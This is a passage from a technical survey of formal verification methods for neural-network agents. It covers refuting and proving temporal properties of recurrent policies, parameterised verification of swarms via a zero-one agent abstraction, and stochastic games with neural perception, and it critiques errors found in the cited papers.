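Hosseini and colleagues also list repeating runs as a way to refute ψ R φ. They argue from a run on which ψ never holds and a violation of φ, but the two may belong to different runs, each of which satisfies ψ R φ. Repeating runs aren't needed here, because a violation of ψ R φ is always a finite run on which φ fails before ψ has become true, so checking bounded runs can find it.

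### Repeating runs

If a run returns to an earlier state and the hidden states are also the same as before, it can repeat the same loop forever. Verification researchers call such a run a lasso. If φ is false throughout the lasso, the run is a counterexample to F φ.

The published algorithm tests a weaker condition. It computes the set of states that the system can reach after t steps without φ becoming true, and reports a refutation if this set overlaps the set for an earlier step. Suppose x increases by 1 at every step and starts at either 0 or 1. The sets are {0, 1} at the start and {1, 2} after one step. Both contain 1, so the algorithm would refute "eventually x ≥ 10", even though both runs reach 10 within ten steps. The two 1s belong to different runs, and neither run repeats a value.

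To repair the test, the verifier has to require that the same run revisits a state. The recursive MILP already has variables for every step of one run, so it needs only a few more constraints:

φ is false at every step from 0 to t
the environment state and all hidden states at step t equal those at some earlier step s.

With one binary variable for each possible s, the solver can choose the earlier step. In the example, x would have to equal x + t for some t ≥ 1, so the program is infeasible and the answer is "unknown". The conference paper and its longer online version both print the faulty test, so a reported refutation of F φ is reliable only if the software compared states along a single run.

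Exact repetition is also rare when states are real numbers. If x starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0 and never repeats, so this method cannot refute "eventually x ≤ 0". Solver tolerances can also cause the method to report a loop that does not exist. If x grows by 10⁻⁷ at every step, a solver that ignores differences below 10⁻⁶ may treat two different states as equal.

### Inductive invariants

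An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step can leave. If φ is true throughout such a set, G φ holds. For the small recurrent network, the set in which z = 0 is an invariant, because a step from z = 0 always leads back to z = 0. This one-step argument proves z ≤ 2 for all time. Interval bounds alone could not prove that z stays at 0, since they allow any value up to 1 after a step from z = 0.

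Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed an early version of this idea for a single agent. Given a set C of environment states, they collect every action the agent might take in C, whatever it remembers, and check that none of these actions leads out of C. Hosseini and colleagues instead search for an invariant in two ways. The "minimal" search begins with the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The "maximal" search begins with every state in the model and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on, until φ is true in every state of the resulting set. If the runs from the initial states also satisfy φ up to that point, they satisfy it forever.

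Suppose x lies between 0 and 8, starts at 1 and halves at every step. The property to prove is that x never exceeds 2. The minimal search adds 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never finishes. The maximal search shrinks the range from 0–8 to 0–4 and then to 0–2, which proves the property.

Both searches can fail even when a simple invariant exists. Suppose the next value is instead 1.5x − 4 when x is above 4. A system at 8 then stays at 8, so the maximal range never shrinks, and the minimal search still adds a new point at every step. Yet the range from 0 to 1 is an invariant, which an engineer could propose and check with a single MILP.

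The published algorithm for invariants needs one more repair, because it tests φ only from the first step onwards and skips the initial states. If x starts at 5 and is 0 from then on, the algorithm would wrongly report that x never exceeds 1. Testing the initial states as well fixes this. The minimal search must also check that every newly reached state was already reachable in fewer steps. This condition has the form "for every … there is …", which a MILP cannot express directly, and the paper doesn't explain how the software checks it.

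### Results on standard test environments

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on three single-agent environments from Gymnasium and one multi-agent environment from PettingZoo, two public libraries for training agents by trial and error. The networks had one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 nodes each. The tests had a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

In Lunar Lander, a neural network with two recurrent layers of 32 nodes controls a spacecraft that has to land in unpredictable wind. The property is that the spacecraft's angle is below a given limit after t steps. The table shows the range of times in seconds for three limits.

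| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | Recursive MILP with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Recursion brought the largest improvement, making the five-step check about 100 times faster. Hosseini and colleagues report that bounds gave a further speedup of about ten times for larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps the speedup was 3.5 to 4 times. Bounds alone settled every case for the first two steps and one case for the third.

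In Cart Pole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The property is that, however long the system runs, the pole's angle never exceeds a given limit and the cart never moves more than one unit from the centre. For a network with two layers of 16 nodes, the software proved this for all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 nodes failed within two steps. For a single layer of 32 nodes, the software proved the property for one angle limit in 41 seconds, but two of the other three checks ran out of time and the third took 7,571 seconds.

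The Cart Pole proofs need independent confirmation. As printed, the property limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell in the other direction would satisfy it. For three of the four limits, the table shows that the maximal search succeeded at the first iteration. That can happen in the printed algorithm only if every state in the model satisfies the property, but the model includes carts up to 4.8 units from the centre. The software must have used a different algorithm or a smaller set of states.

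The 32-node network's proof is for the strictest limit, π/40, so the looser limits should follow from it. The Lunar Lander results have the same oddity at the third step, where bounds alone settled the strictest limit but not the looser ones. Both results would make sense if the columns were labelled in reverse order.

In Pendulum, the property is that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, though it need not stay there. The search went up to 20 steps. It took 32 to 183 seconds for a ten-node network, which performed worst of the three that the group trained. It took 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for a 20-node network, and ran out of time in three of four cases for a network with two layers of ten nodes. The ten-node results contain another inconsistency. The search stopped after 15 steps for ε = 0.15, 13 for ε = 0.10 and 19 for ε = 0.05. If it refuted the property for ε = 0.10,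 it found a run that repeats by step 13 without reaching 0.90. That run never reaches 0.95 either, so the search for ε = 0.05 should also have stopped by step 13. If it proved the property for ε = 0.10, the same proof would cover ε = 0.15, so that search should have stopped by step 13 too.

In the multi-agent test, Simple Spread, two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight nodes, have to cover the same number of landmarks. The properties concern only the first agent and are bounded versions of F G p and G F p, for up to nine steps, where p means that the agent is within 0.1 of a landmark. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. With both two and four agents, the paper reports that the bounded F G p is true and the bounded G F p is false. This is impossible, because an agent that reaches a landmark and stays there also satisfies the bounded G F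 p. The labels are probably swapped, in which case the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay.

These environments also involve trigonometric functions, which the group replaced with piecewise-linear approximations without reporting the size of the error. In a proof about all future steps, even a tiny error per step could add up. An invariant set avoids this problem if one step of the approximate system takes every state in the set inside its boundary by more than the largest approximation error, because the real system then stays in the set too.

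### Estimating how often a policy fails

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates what share of the memories an agent could have in a given situation would make it choose a bad action. It uses sampling because computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

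During training, the method records which hidden states occur in which situations. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state is possible in a given situation. It then generates random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the bad action. By a standard statistical bound, about 10,400 accepted samples are enough to keep the sampling error within 2 percentage points with 99.95% confidence.

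Filtering out impossible memories with a classifier makes a large difference to the estimate. For an agent that has to avoid obstacles on a four-by-four grid, sampling gave an estimate of 1.42% with the classifier and 23.87% without it. An exact calculation gave 1.44%. The sampling took 0.03 seconds and the exact calculation took 223 seconds.

In the multi-agent test, two agents must push a box together, and a violation occurs when an agent in front of the box does not push. The estimated violation rate for the worse of the two agents was 1.18% on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.73% on a 20-by-20 grid, with error margins of 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence. Each margin is larger than its estimate, so the results are compatible with no violations.

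The stated margins may also be too small, because the theorem behind them concerns violations as a share of all hidden states, while the reported percentages are shares of the hidden states the classifier accepted. On a 16-by-16 navigation grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of test cases and accepted about 12.7% of the random samples. If it makes errors at the same rate on those samples, up to 13% of the accepted hidden states could be impossible, but the stated margin is 2.61 percentage points.

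Sampling has practical advantages over the exact methods. It works with gated recurrent units, a common type of memory whose activation functions are not piecewise-linear, and it takes milliseconds. But it examines each agent separately, one decision at a time instead of over a whole run, and it works only in environments with finitely many states and observations. Also, a rate of 1% does not mean that the agent fails 1% of the time, because the method gives every accepted memory equal weight, however rarely it occurs.

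The estimates can show where a policy is weakest. On an eight-by-eight grid, Marzari and Marchesini mapped the violation rate for each cell and found that failures depended on particular positions near obstacles, although the agent had performed well in training. For a piecewise-linear policy, an engineer could use such a map to choose starting states for an exact check.

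## Systems with any number of agents

The results for Simple Spread apply only to systems of two or four agents. The designer of a robot swarm often does not know in advance how many robots it will have, because robots break down and operators add new ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), point out that a simple rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail with eleven.

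Checking a single agent is not enough, because agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, which is about language models that can run programs. Checking systems of every size in turn would never end, and *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that the larger systems would need an infeasible amount of time and memory.

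For programmed agents, researchers therefore look for a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking every system up to that size is enough to verify all larger ones. According to Kouvaros, the problem is undecidable in general and some systems have no cutoff, typically because they contain a cycle whose number of repetitions is limited by the number of agents. In 2024, Kouvaros and colleagues extended this work to agents that perceive through neural networks. Their method is sound and complete, but only for properties with a fixed number of steps and for agents that cannot count each other.

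### One template, many copies

The model consists of an environment and one agent template, which has the same components as an agent in a neural interpreted system. S(n) is the system with n copies of the template. All copies start in the same local state.

An agent's next private state depends on its local state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions the agents have just performed. This set does not identify which agents performed each action or how many did. If three robots push and two wait, the set is {push, wait}, and it would be the same if one pushed and a hundred waited.

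Properties refer to agents through variables. For example,

∀v₁,v₂ EX^k (alive(v₁) ∧ alive(v₂))

means that for any two agents there is a path on which both are alive after k steps. The number of variables is m, here 2. Since the agents are interchangeable, it is enough to check the formula for agents 1 and 2. The property holds for any number of agents if it is true in S(n) for every n ≥ m.

As printed, the 2024 definition also lets v₁ and v₂ stand for the same agent. A property such as "v₁ can go in while v₂ stays out" would then be false at every size, even if agents 1 and 2 could do it. The 2015 swarm paper requires the variables to stand for different agents, and the reduction to agents 1 and 2 also depends on this.

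### The zero-one agent

Suppose some robots stand in front of a door that closes by itself. A robot's private state x is 0 outside and 1 inside. Its perception network computes y = ReLU(1 − x), so the percept is 1 outside and 0 inside, and the robot has two possible local states, "out" and "in". The protocol permits "hold" and "go" outside, and only "wait" inside. A robot that chooses "go" gets in if at least one robot is holding the door, and otherwise stays outside. A robot that holds the door also stays outside. All robots start outside.

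Kouvaros and colleagues cover systems of every size at once by keeping the m agents that the property names and replacing all the others with a single "zero-one" agent. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of the replaced agents is in. In the door example, its possible states are {out}, {in} and {out, in}.

One step of this abstract model runs as follows.

1. For each occupied local state, the zero-one agent chooses one or more of the permitted actions. These are the actions that at least one agent in that local state performs.
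2. These actions and those of the named agents form the set of actions for this step.
3. The template's transition function gives a new private state for each chosen pair of local state and action.
4. The network computes a percept for each new private state, and the resulting local states form the zero-one agent's new state.

With one named robot, the first step has six possibilities.

| Robot 1 | The others | Robot 1 afterwards | The others afterwards |
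|---|---|---|---|
| hold | all hold | out | {out} |
| hold | all go | out | {in} |
| hold | some hold, some go | out | {out, in} |
| go | all hold | in | {out} |
| go | all go | out | {out} |
| go | some hold, some go | in | {out, in} |

These six rows cover the first step of every system with two or more robots. In a system of 1,001 robots, they replace 2^1001 joint actions.

The published definition puts the new private states in one set and the new percepts in another, but a program has to keep each private state paired with its percept. Otherwise the abstract model could contain a robot that is inside but perceives that it is outside.

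### From the abstract model to real systems

One model simulates another up to k steps if, for k steps, it can match every step the other takes, with the same propositions true of the named agents at each step. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three results about such simulations.

- The abstract model simulates every system with at least m + 1 agents. Any step of a real system becomes a step of the abstract model once we ignore how many agents do each thing.
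- For every k, some large enough system simulates the abstract model up to k steps. The rows in which some robots hold and some go need at least two other robots, and later steps may split each group again. If a template has at most c actions in any local state, m + c^k agents are always enough.
- Every system simulates every smaller one. An extra agent can copy an existing agent, since both start in the same local state, and the copy adds nothing to the set of actions.

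For an "on all paths" property, Kouvaros and colleagues check both the abstract model and S(m), but checking the abstract model is enough. They also check S(m) because the zero-one agent stands for at least one additional agent, so the abstract model does not obviously cover a system of exactly m agents. But by the copying argument, every run of S(m) reappears in S(m + 1), which the abstract model covers.

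Checking only the smallest system would not be enough. A robot on its own is always still outside after one step, because no other robot can hold the door for it. With a second robot, it can be inside after one step. This violation appears in the two rows of the abstract model where robot 1 ends up inside.

If the abstract model has a path that satisfies an "on some path" property, some large enough system has one too, but smaller systems may not. For example, the abstract model has a path on which robots 1 and 2 are both inside after one step, but a real system needs at least three robots to do this, because one must hold the door. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore look for the smallest system that simulates the abstract model for the required number of steps, and check every size up to that one.

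The copying argument shortens this search as well. If an "on some path" property holds at one size, it holds at every larger size, so checking S(m) alone settles whether it holds at all sizes. If it fails at size m, checking the abstract model shows whether it holds at any size. If it does, checking sizes m + 1, m + 2 and so on will find the smallest such size, which is at most m + c^k.

A formula cannot mix the path operators "on all paths" and "on some path", because the abstract model and the real systems may disagree about formulas in which the two alternate. A step of a real system can leave a single robot in a local state, and that robot can't hold the door and go through it at the same time, whereas the zero-one agent can always do both.

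### Emergence thresholds

An emergence threshold for a property is a number t such that the property holds in every system with t or more agents. The number 3 is a threshold for "robots 1 and 2 can both be inside after one step". Every larger number is also a threshold, since t need not be the smallest such number.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio introduced the idea for swarms of programmed robots. Their example is the Beta algorithm, which makes robots turn around when they lose contact with their neighbours. On a five-by-five grid, they asked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be connected to all the others for good. They calculated that the answer is the same for all swarms of 16 or more robots, so they needed to check only a swarm of 16. The check showed that not every robot knows this.

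In the neural model, only "on some path" properties can become true as the number of agents grows. The copying argument shows that if an "on all paths" property holds at some size, it also holds at every smaller size down to m, so adding agents can make such a property false but cannot make it true.

### The guarding game

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a colony needs at least one guard at every step. Each agent has between 0 and 4 health points and starts with 3. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if someone is guarding, but if nobody is, every agent loses 3. An agent whose health reaches 0 dies permanently.

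The perception network takes the agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer may guard or rest, and any other living agent must rest. The network has two hidden layers of four ReLU nodes each. It was trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from rewards to estimate the value of each action. Four agents with identical copies of the network played the game during training.

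The first property was that two given agents are both alive after k steps on some path. With two agents in the colony, it holds for k = 2 but fails for k = 3, 4 and 5. With three agents, it holds for all four values of k, so 3 is an emergence threshold.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result. In the table, agents A, B and C take turns to guard.

| After step | Guard | Health of two agents | Health of three agents |
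|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | A | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | B | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 3 | A of two, C of three | 0, 3 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | A | – | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | B | – | 2, 2, 4 |

Two agents have no better option. After two steps both have health 2, so whoever guards next dies, and if neither guards, both die. This is true whatever the network computes. Three agents return to health 2, 2 and 4 after the fifth step, so they can continue forever, provided that the network makes agents volunteer at health 3 and 4. Larger colonies can do the same if the extra agents copy C, so the conclusion holds for a colony of a thousand even though the network was trained in a colony of four.

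The table below shows the time in seconds to check each size directly, using VENMAS on a desktop computer with a one-hour limit.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 5.49 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.7 | 95.8 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.6 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The times mostly grow with the number of agents, though at five steps the check took much less time for the colony of four than for the colony of three. Only the first two rows matter for the conclusion. The paper reports that two agents are enough to simulate the abstract model for two steps, but this does not fit its definition. In the abstract model, the two named agents can both guard first while the others rest. In the next step, both survive if another agent guards and both die if nobody does. A colony of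 two never reaches a state from which both outcomes are possible. The findings still hold because they follow from the checks at sizes two and three and the copying argument.

The second property was that m given agents are alive after k steps on all paths, for m = 2 and m = 3. It fails after one step, because the protocol lets volunteers rest, and if everyone rests at the start, everyone drops from 3 to 0 and dies. Dead agents stay dead, so the property also fails for every larger k. With the abstract model, the checks that finished still took up to 2,197 seconds, for m = 3 and k = 5. For both values of m, the checks for k = 4 and k = 5 finished, but those for k = 3 and k = 6 timed out.

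Forcing volunteers to guard would not save the colony. All the agents have health 3 and the same percept, so they would all guard in the first step and drop to health 1. In the second step they would again all do the same thing, and they would all die whether they guarded or rested. Identical agents can take turns only if something makes them differ, such as a random choice or a rota.

The game is a small test of neural perception because health has only five possible values. A table with five entries could replace the network, and MCMAS, a model checker for programmed agents, could then check the game at any fixed size. The experiment shows that the reduction from any number of agents to a few works, but it does not show how the reduction performs when a network reads real-valued inputs.

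### What the model cannot express

Agents cannot respond to how many agents perform an action. The model cannot represent the rule that lifting a box takes two robots, because it records only the set of actions performed, which is {lift} whether one robot lifts or two. For the same reason, it cannot represent votes, quorums or congestion.

The model also cannot describe a tunnel that admits one robot at a time. The set of actions includes the agent's own, so an agent that enters the tunnel can't tell whether another agent entered too. *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) instead uses the set of the other agents' actions, which lets an agent detect that it was the only one to enter. The paper's proof that verification is undecidable in general depends on this ability.

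Collision avoidance, the most obvious requirement for a swarm, does not fit the model either. If a robot's position is part of its local state, all robots start in the same place and one robot can copy another's every move, so the property "no two robots are ever in the same place" fails for every swarm of two or more robots. Storing the positions in the environment does not help, because the environment has a fixed number of variables.

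The abstract model can also become very large. In the guarding game, the five values of health give the zero-one agent 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible states, and a template with 20 local states would give it more than a million. If private states contain real numbers, there are infinitely many possible sets of local states, although within k steps the other agents can occupy at most c^k local states at once. With two actions and ten steps, the program may have to evaluate the network for up to 1,024 local states.

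Every agent must also come from the same template. For programmed agents, Kouvaros describes methods that allow several types of agent, and others that calculate what proportion of faulty agents a swarm can tolerate. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks that a system with any number of programmed agents never reaches an unsafe state, such as one with two agents in a restricted area. Its method searches backwards from the unsafe states and needs no limit on the number of steps.

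### Abilities and larger swarms

The 2024 method handles only temporal properties, so it cannot show that some of the agents can ensure the colony's survival. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already studied the abilities of programmed agents in 2016. In one of their examples, any number of trains share a tunnel, and they ask whether one priority train can keep all ordinary trains out forever. They require uniform strategies. If agents could see the whole global state, they would know how many agents there were, and the problem would be undecidable. They give a complete method for a restricted class of systems in which agents share resources such as the tunnel and no agent can be shut out for good.

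Kouvaros and colleagues name strategic properties of neural agents as future work, and a limited search found no published follow-up. The zero-one agent seems to be enough for formulas of the form ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ, where Γ contains only named agents, given a fixed number of steps and the permissive strategies of bATL*. If Γ has a choice that works against everything the zero-one agent can do, the same choice works against any number of real agents. Otherwise, a large enough group of real agents can carry out the zero-one agent's replies.

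In the guarding game, this gives a stronger result than the published one. Three agents that take turns guarding can keep themselves alive whatever the others do, because once one of them is guarding, nobody else's action affects their health. They need a step counter because C has health 4 in both the second and third steps, but must rest in the second and guard in the third.

Research on physical swarms mostly takes a different approach. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, describes extending guarantees from one drone to a swarm as a critical open challenge. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) check for collisions during the flight instead of beforehand. Each drone computes a box containing every position it could reach in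 the next four seconds, broadcasts the box by radio and checks whether it overlaps with the boxes it receives. The group tested this outdoors with eight drones. One check took about half a second, including 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for broadcasting. The size of the swarm does not have to be known in advance, but each check covers only the next four seconds and the drones whose messages arrive in time.

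## Agents and environments with chance: stochastic games with neural perception

The methods described so far give every possible outcome the same weight, however unlikely. The agent on the frozen lake, for example, cannot guarantee that it will reach the goal, because it might slip against the edge at every step. If its three possible moves are equally likely, the chance of slipping this way ten times in a row is 1 in 59,049. A designer would rather know how likely the agent is to reach the goal.

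Chance also gives agents new options. Suppose again that two aircraft are at the same altitude and each pilot must climb or descend 60 feet. ⟪own⟫X safe is false, because the intruder's pilot might make the same choice as the ownship's. But if the ownship's pilot tosses a coin to decide and the intruder's pilot cannot see the result, the aircraft end up safely apart with probability ½, whatever the intruder's pilot does.

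This is a matrix game. One player chooses a row of a table, the other chooses a column at the same time, and the entry is the first player's payoff. The value of the game is the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee by choosing rows at random with suitable probabilities. A linear program computes this value. Here, if the ownship climbs with probability x₁ and descends with probability x₂, the program maximises v subject to x₁ ≥ v, x₂ ≥ v and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which gives v = ½.

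*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a model checker that solves sequences of such games for systems with finitely many states. A user can enter the query ⟪own⟫P_max=?[F^≤3 safe] instead of checking whether ⟪own⟫X^3 safe is true. PRISM-games then returns the highest probability of reaching safety within three steps that the ownship can guarantee, whatever the other agents do. Users can write similar queries for expected rewards or costs.

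### Games with neural perception

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend these games to agents that perceive a continuous environment through neural networks. In the terms used here, each agent in a neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game has

- finitely many private states and percepts,
- finitely many actions, and a function that says which of them its local state permits,
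- an observation function, which a neural classifier computes from the agents' private states and the environment's state,
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next private state.

The environment's state is a list of real numbers that changes depending on the agents' joint action. The change may be random, as long as each joint action has only finitely many possible results. As in a neural interpreted system, the agents perceive the environment at the end of each step. But a real-valued quantity such as a climb rate has to be part of the environment's state, because each agent has only finitely many private states.

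The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. The first player tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …,

where rₖ is the reward at step k and the discount β is a number between 0 and 1. The second player tries to minimise it. With more than two agents, the agents form two opposing coalitions.

### Computing values region by region

There are infinitely many states, so a program cannot store a value for each one. Yan and colleagues' value iteration algorithm instead stores one value for each of finitely many regions.

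1. For each percept, compute its pre-image, the set of environment states in which the network produces that percept.
2. Cut the resulting regions further so that the reward is constant on each, and give every region the value 0.
3. For each joint action, work out which region each state leads to. Cut the regions again so that all the states in a piece lead to the same regions.
4. Choose one state in each piece and solve its matrix game. The entry for a joint action is the immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state.
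5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values hardly change.

For a ReLU network, the pre-images consist of polytopes (regions with flat sides), which come from the same division into active and inactive nodes that the MILP encodings use. Large networks are a greater problem for value iteration than for a MILP solver, because value iteration needs every region that occurs in the state space, while the solver can discard many cases together.

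### One update by hand

Suppose a robot is at position x ≥ 0 and has the perception network of the one-dimensional agent, so it perceives "near" when x is below 1.5 and "far" otherwise. At each step the robot chooses one of two tracks, and a rival simultaneously blocks one of them. If the robot chooses track 1 and it is open, the robot moves to x + 1. If it chooses track 2 and it is open, the robot moves to x + 1 with probability ½ and otherwise stays at x. If the chosen track is blocked, the robot stays at x. The reward is 1 when the percept is "far" and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.9.

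The first update gives the immediate rewards, 0 on "near" and 1 on "far". In the second, the algorithm must split the "near" region at 0.5, because a one-unit move reaches "far" only from 0.5 onwards. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the expected value of the next state is as follows.

| | Rival blocks track 1 | Rival blocks track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes track 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot takes track 2 | ½ | 0 |

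If the robot takes track 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is (1 − p)/2 when the rival blocks track 1 and p when the rival blocks track 2. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when they are equal, at p = ⅓, so the value of the game is ⅓. The robot should take the unreliable track twice as often as the reliable one, because the rival has more reason to block the reliable one. The new value of the region is 0 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3.

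| Update | 0 ≤ x < 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ x < 1.5 | x ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 2.71 |
| limit | 5.625 | 7.5 | 10 |

No further cuts are needed, because no position on the line is one unit to the left of the cut at 0.5. In other games, the number of regions can grow with every update.

### When values exist and the iteration converges

A game has a value if the most that the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second player can limit it. Yan and colleagues prove that a unique value exists in every state, and that the iteration converges to it, under these conditions:

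- each percept and each reward is constant on finitely many regions,
- for every joint action, step 3 needs only finitely many cuts, and the environment's transition function satisfies a technical condition that keeps probabilities well defined,
- both players see the full state,
- β is less than 1.

A ReLU classifier meets the condition on percepts if a fixed rule breaks ties between scores. The condition on rewards allows a reward of 1 if safe and 0 otherwise, but not a reward equal to the altitude.

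The iteration converges because each update multiplies the largest error by at most β. Yan and colleagues point out that stopping when the values change by less than ε does not guarantee an error below ε. If the program measures the change over the whole state space, a standard result bounds the remaining error by βε/(1 − β), which is 9ε for β = 0.9. Yan and colleagues suggest comparing values at a finite set of points, which could miss a region where the values are still changing by more than ε.

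The same updates can answer questions about a fixed number of steps. If the values start at 1 where φ is true and 0 elsewhere, and there are no other rewards, k updates without a discount (β = 1) give the highest probability of φ at step k that a coalition Γ can guarantee. This probability is 1 exactly where ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ is true with chance counted as one of Γ's opponents. Where the formula is false, the probability measures how far Γ is from a guarantee.

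### Two cars and two parking spots

Yan and colleagues tested value iteration on two vehicles in a square with sides of length 4. The first vehicle tries to park in its chosen spot, and the second tries to crash into the first. Each perceives which of 16 cells the vehicles are in. If the first vehicle perceives that the second is closer to its chosen spot and both are heading there, it switches to the other spot with probability ½.

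With β = 0.6, the program took 46 iterations and 3,825 seconds, and ended with 4,096 regions for each of the two possible choices of spot. This run used a linear classifier whose cells are exact squares. Yan and colleagues also trained a neural network with ten hidden nodes and computed its regions, but did not report solving the game with it. They describe a second algorithm, policy iteration, which avoids solving matrix games, but they implemented only value iteration.

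In one corner, where the first vehicle cannot avoid a crash, the solution has it turn away from its spot because discounting reduces the penalty for a later crash. A designer who wants to know whether a crash will happen at all should therefore use a fixed number of steps or a discount close to 1.

### Acting on beliefs

Both players see the full state, so the objection to the permissive reading of ⟪Γ⟫ applies to these games as well. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) addresses it for one of the two players, while the opponent still sees everything. The first player has access only to its private states, its percepts and its own past actions. It must choose its actions with the same probabilities after any two histories that look the same to it, so its strategy is uniform in the sense used earlier, but with unlimited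 memory.

The partially informed player acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states. After each step, it rules out the states that would have produced a different percept and updates the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the one-dimensional agent, which is safe below 0.1 or above 1.9, starts at 0.5 or 1.4 with equal probability. Going left succeeds only from 0.5, and going right only from 1.4. With full information the agent always succeeds, but if it can act only on its belief about where it started, it succeeds with probability ½. If it starts at 0.5 with probability 0.9, going left succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability of success therefore depends on the initial probabilities, which the designer has to justify. A cautious alternative is to let the opponent choose the start secretly. The agent can then guarantee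 a success probability of ½ by tossing a coin to choose its direction.

Giving the opponent full information is also a cautious assumption, because a player can guarantee at least as much against a less informed opponent. It simplifies the computation too, because the opponent can work out the first player's belief, so neither player needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. But a game of this kind with a continuous state space may not have a value, and Yan and colleagues consider only games that do.

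Their algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the value at the initial belief. It repeatedly explores beliefs where the two bounds are far apart and tightens them there. The user can stop the program at any time, and both bounds will be valid. In practice, the algorithm represents a belief as a finite list of weighted states.

In one test, a pursuer hunts an evader in a three-by-three square. The pursuer perceives its own cell through a network with 14 hidden nodes, whose pre-images consist of 48 polytopes, and it cannot see the evader. It earns 100 for each step it spends in the same cell as the evader. In the other test, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. A network trained on street videos uses two successive positions to classify the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross.

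| Game | β | Minutes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 15 | 5.07 | 9.18 |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 120 | 5.28 | 6.63 |
| One pursuer, two possible starts | 0.7 | 120 | 4.53 | 11.57 |
| One pursuer, less accurate network | 0.99 | 3 | 34.97 | 35.97 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 120 | 14.13 | 39.94 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.7 | 120 | 620.54 | 666.67 |

Only the game with the less accurate network converged within the time limit. In simulations, the pursuer using this network often misjudged which cell it was in, and the evader hid where the pursuer never went. All the tests started from beliefs with only one or two possible states, so there was little uncertainty at first.

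The car's result is weaker than it looks. A crash carries a penalty of 200, and the bounds make sense if the program added 200 to every reward, so that never crashing has a value of 666.67. The lower bound then allows a discounted penalty of up to 46. A crash five steps after the start contributes only 200 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 34, so the bound does not rule out that the car is sure to crash at that step. From another start, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, and Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe.

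In 2024 the group followed this with a method that computes strategies during play instead of in advance. Research on the underlying games continues, for example in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which cites the work on PRISM-games.

### When the pilots have compatible aims

In a zero-sum game, the opponent wants the first player to fail. Two pilots normally both want to avoid a collision, so *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone.

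A game can have several equilibria, and some are poor. In the game where each pilot must climb or descend 60 feet, it is an equilibrium for the ownship to climb and the intruder to descend, and so is the reverse. It is also an equilibrium for both pilots to toss coins, though they then fail half the time. In a correlated equilibrium, the pilots follow a shared signal, such as an instruction for one to climb and the other to descend. Yan and colleagues look for the equilibrium with the highest total reward, and require the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history.

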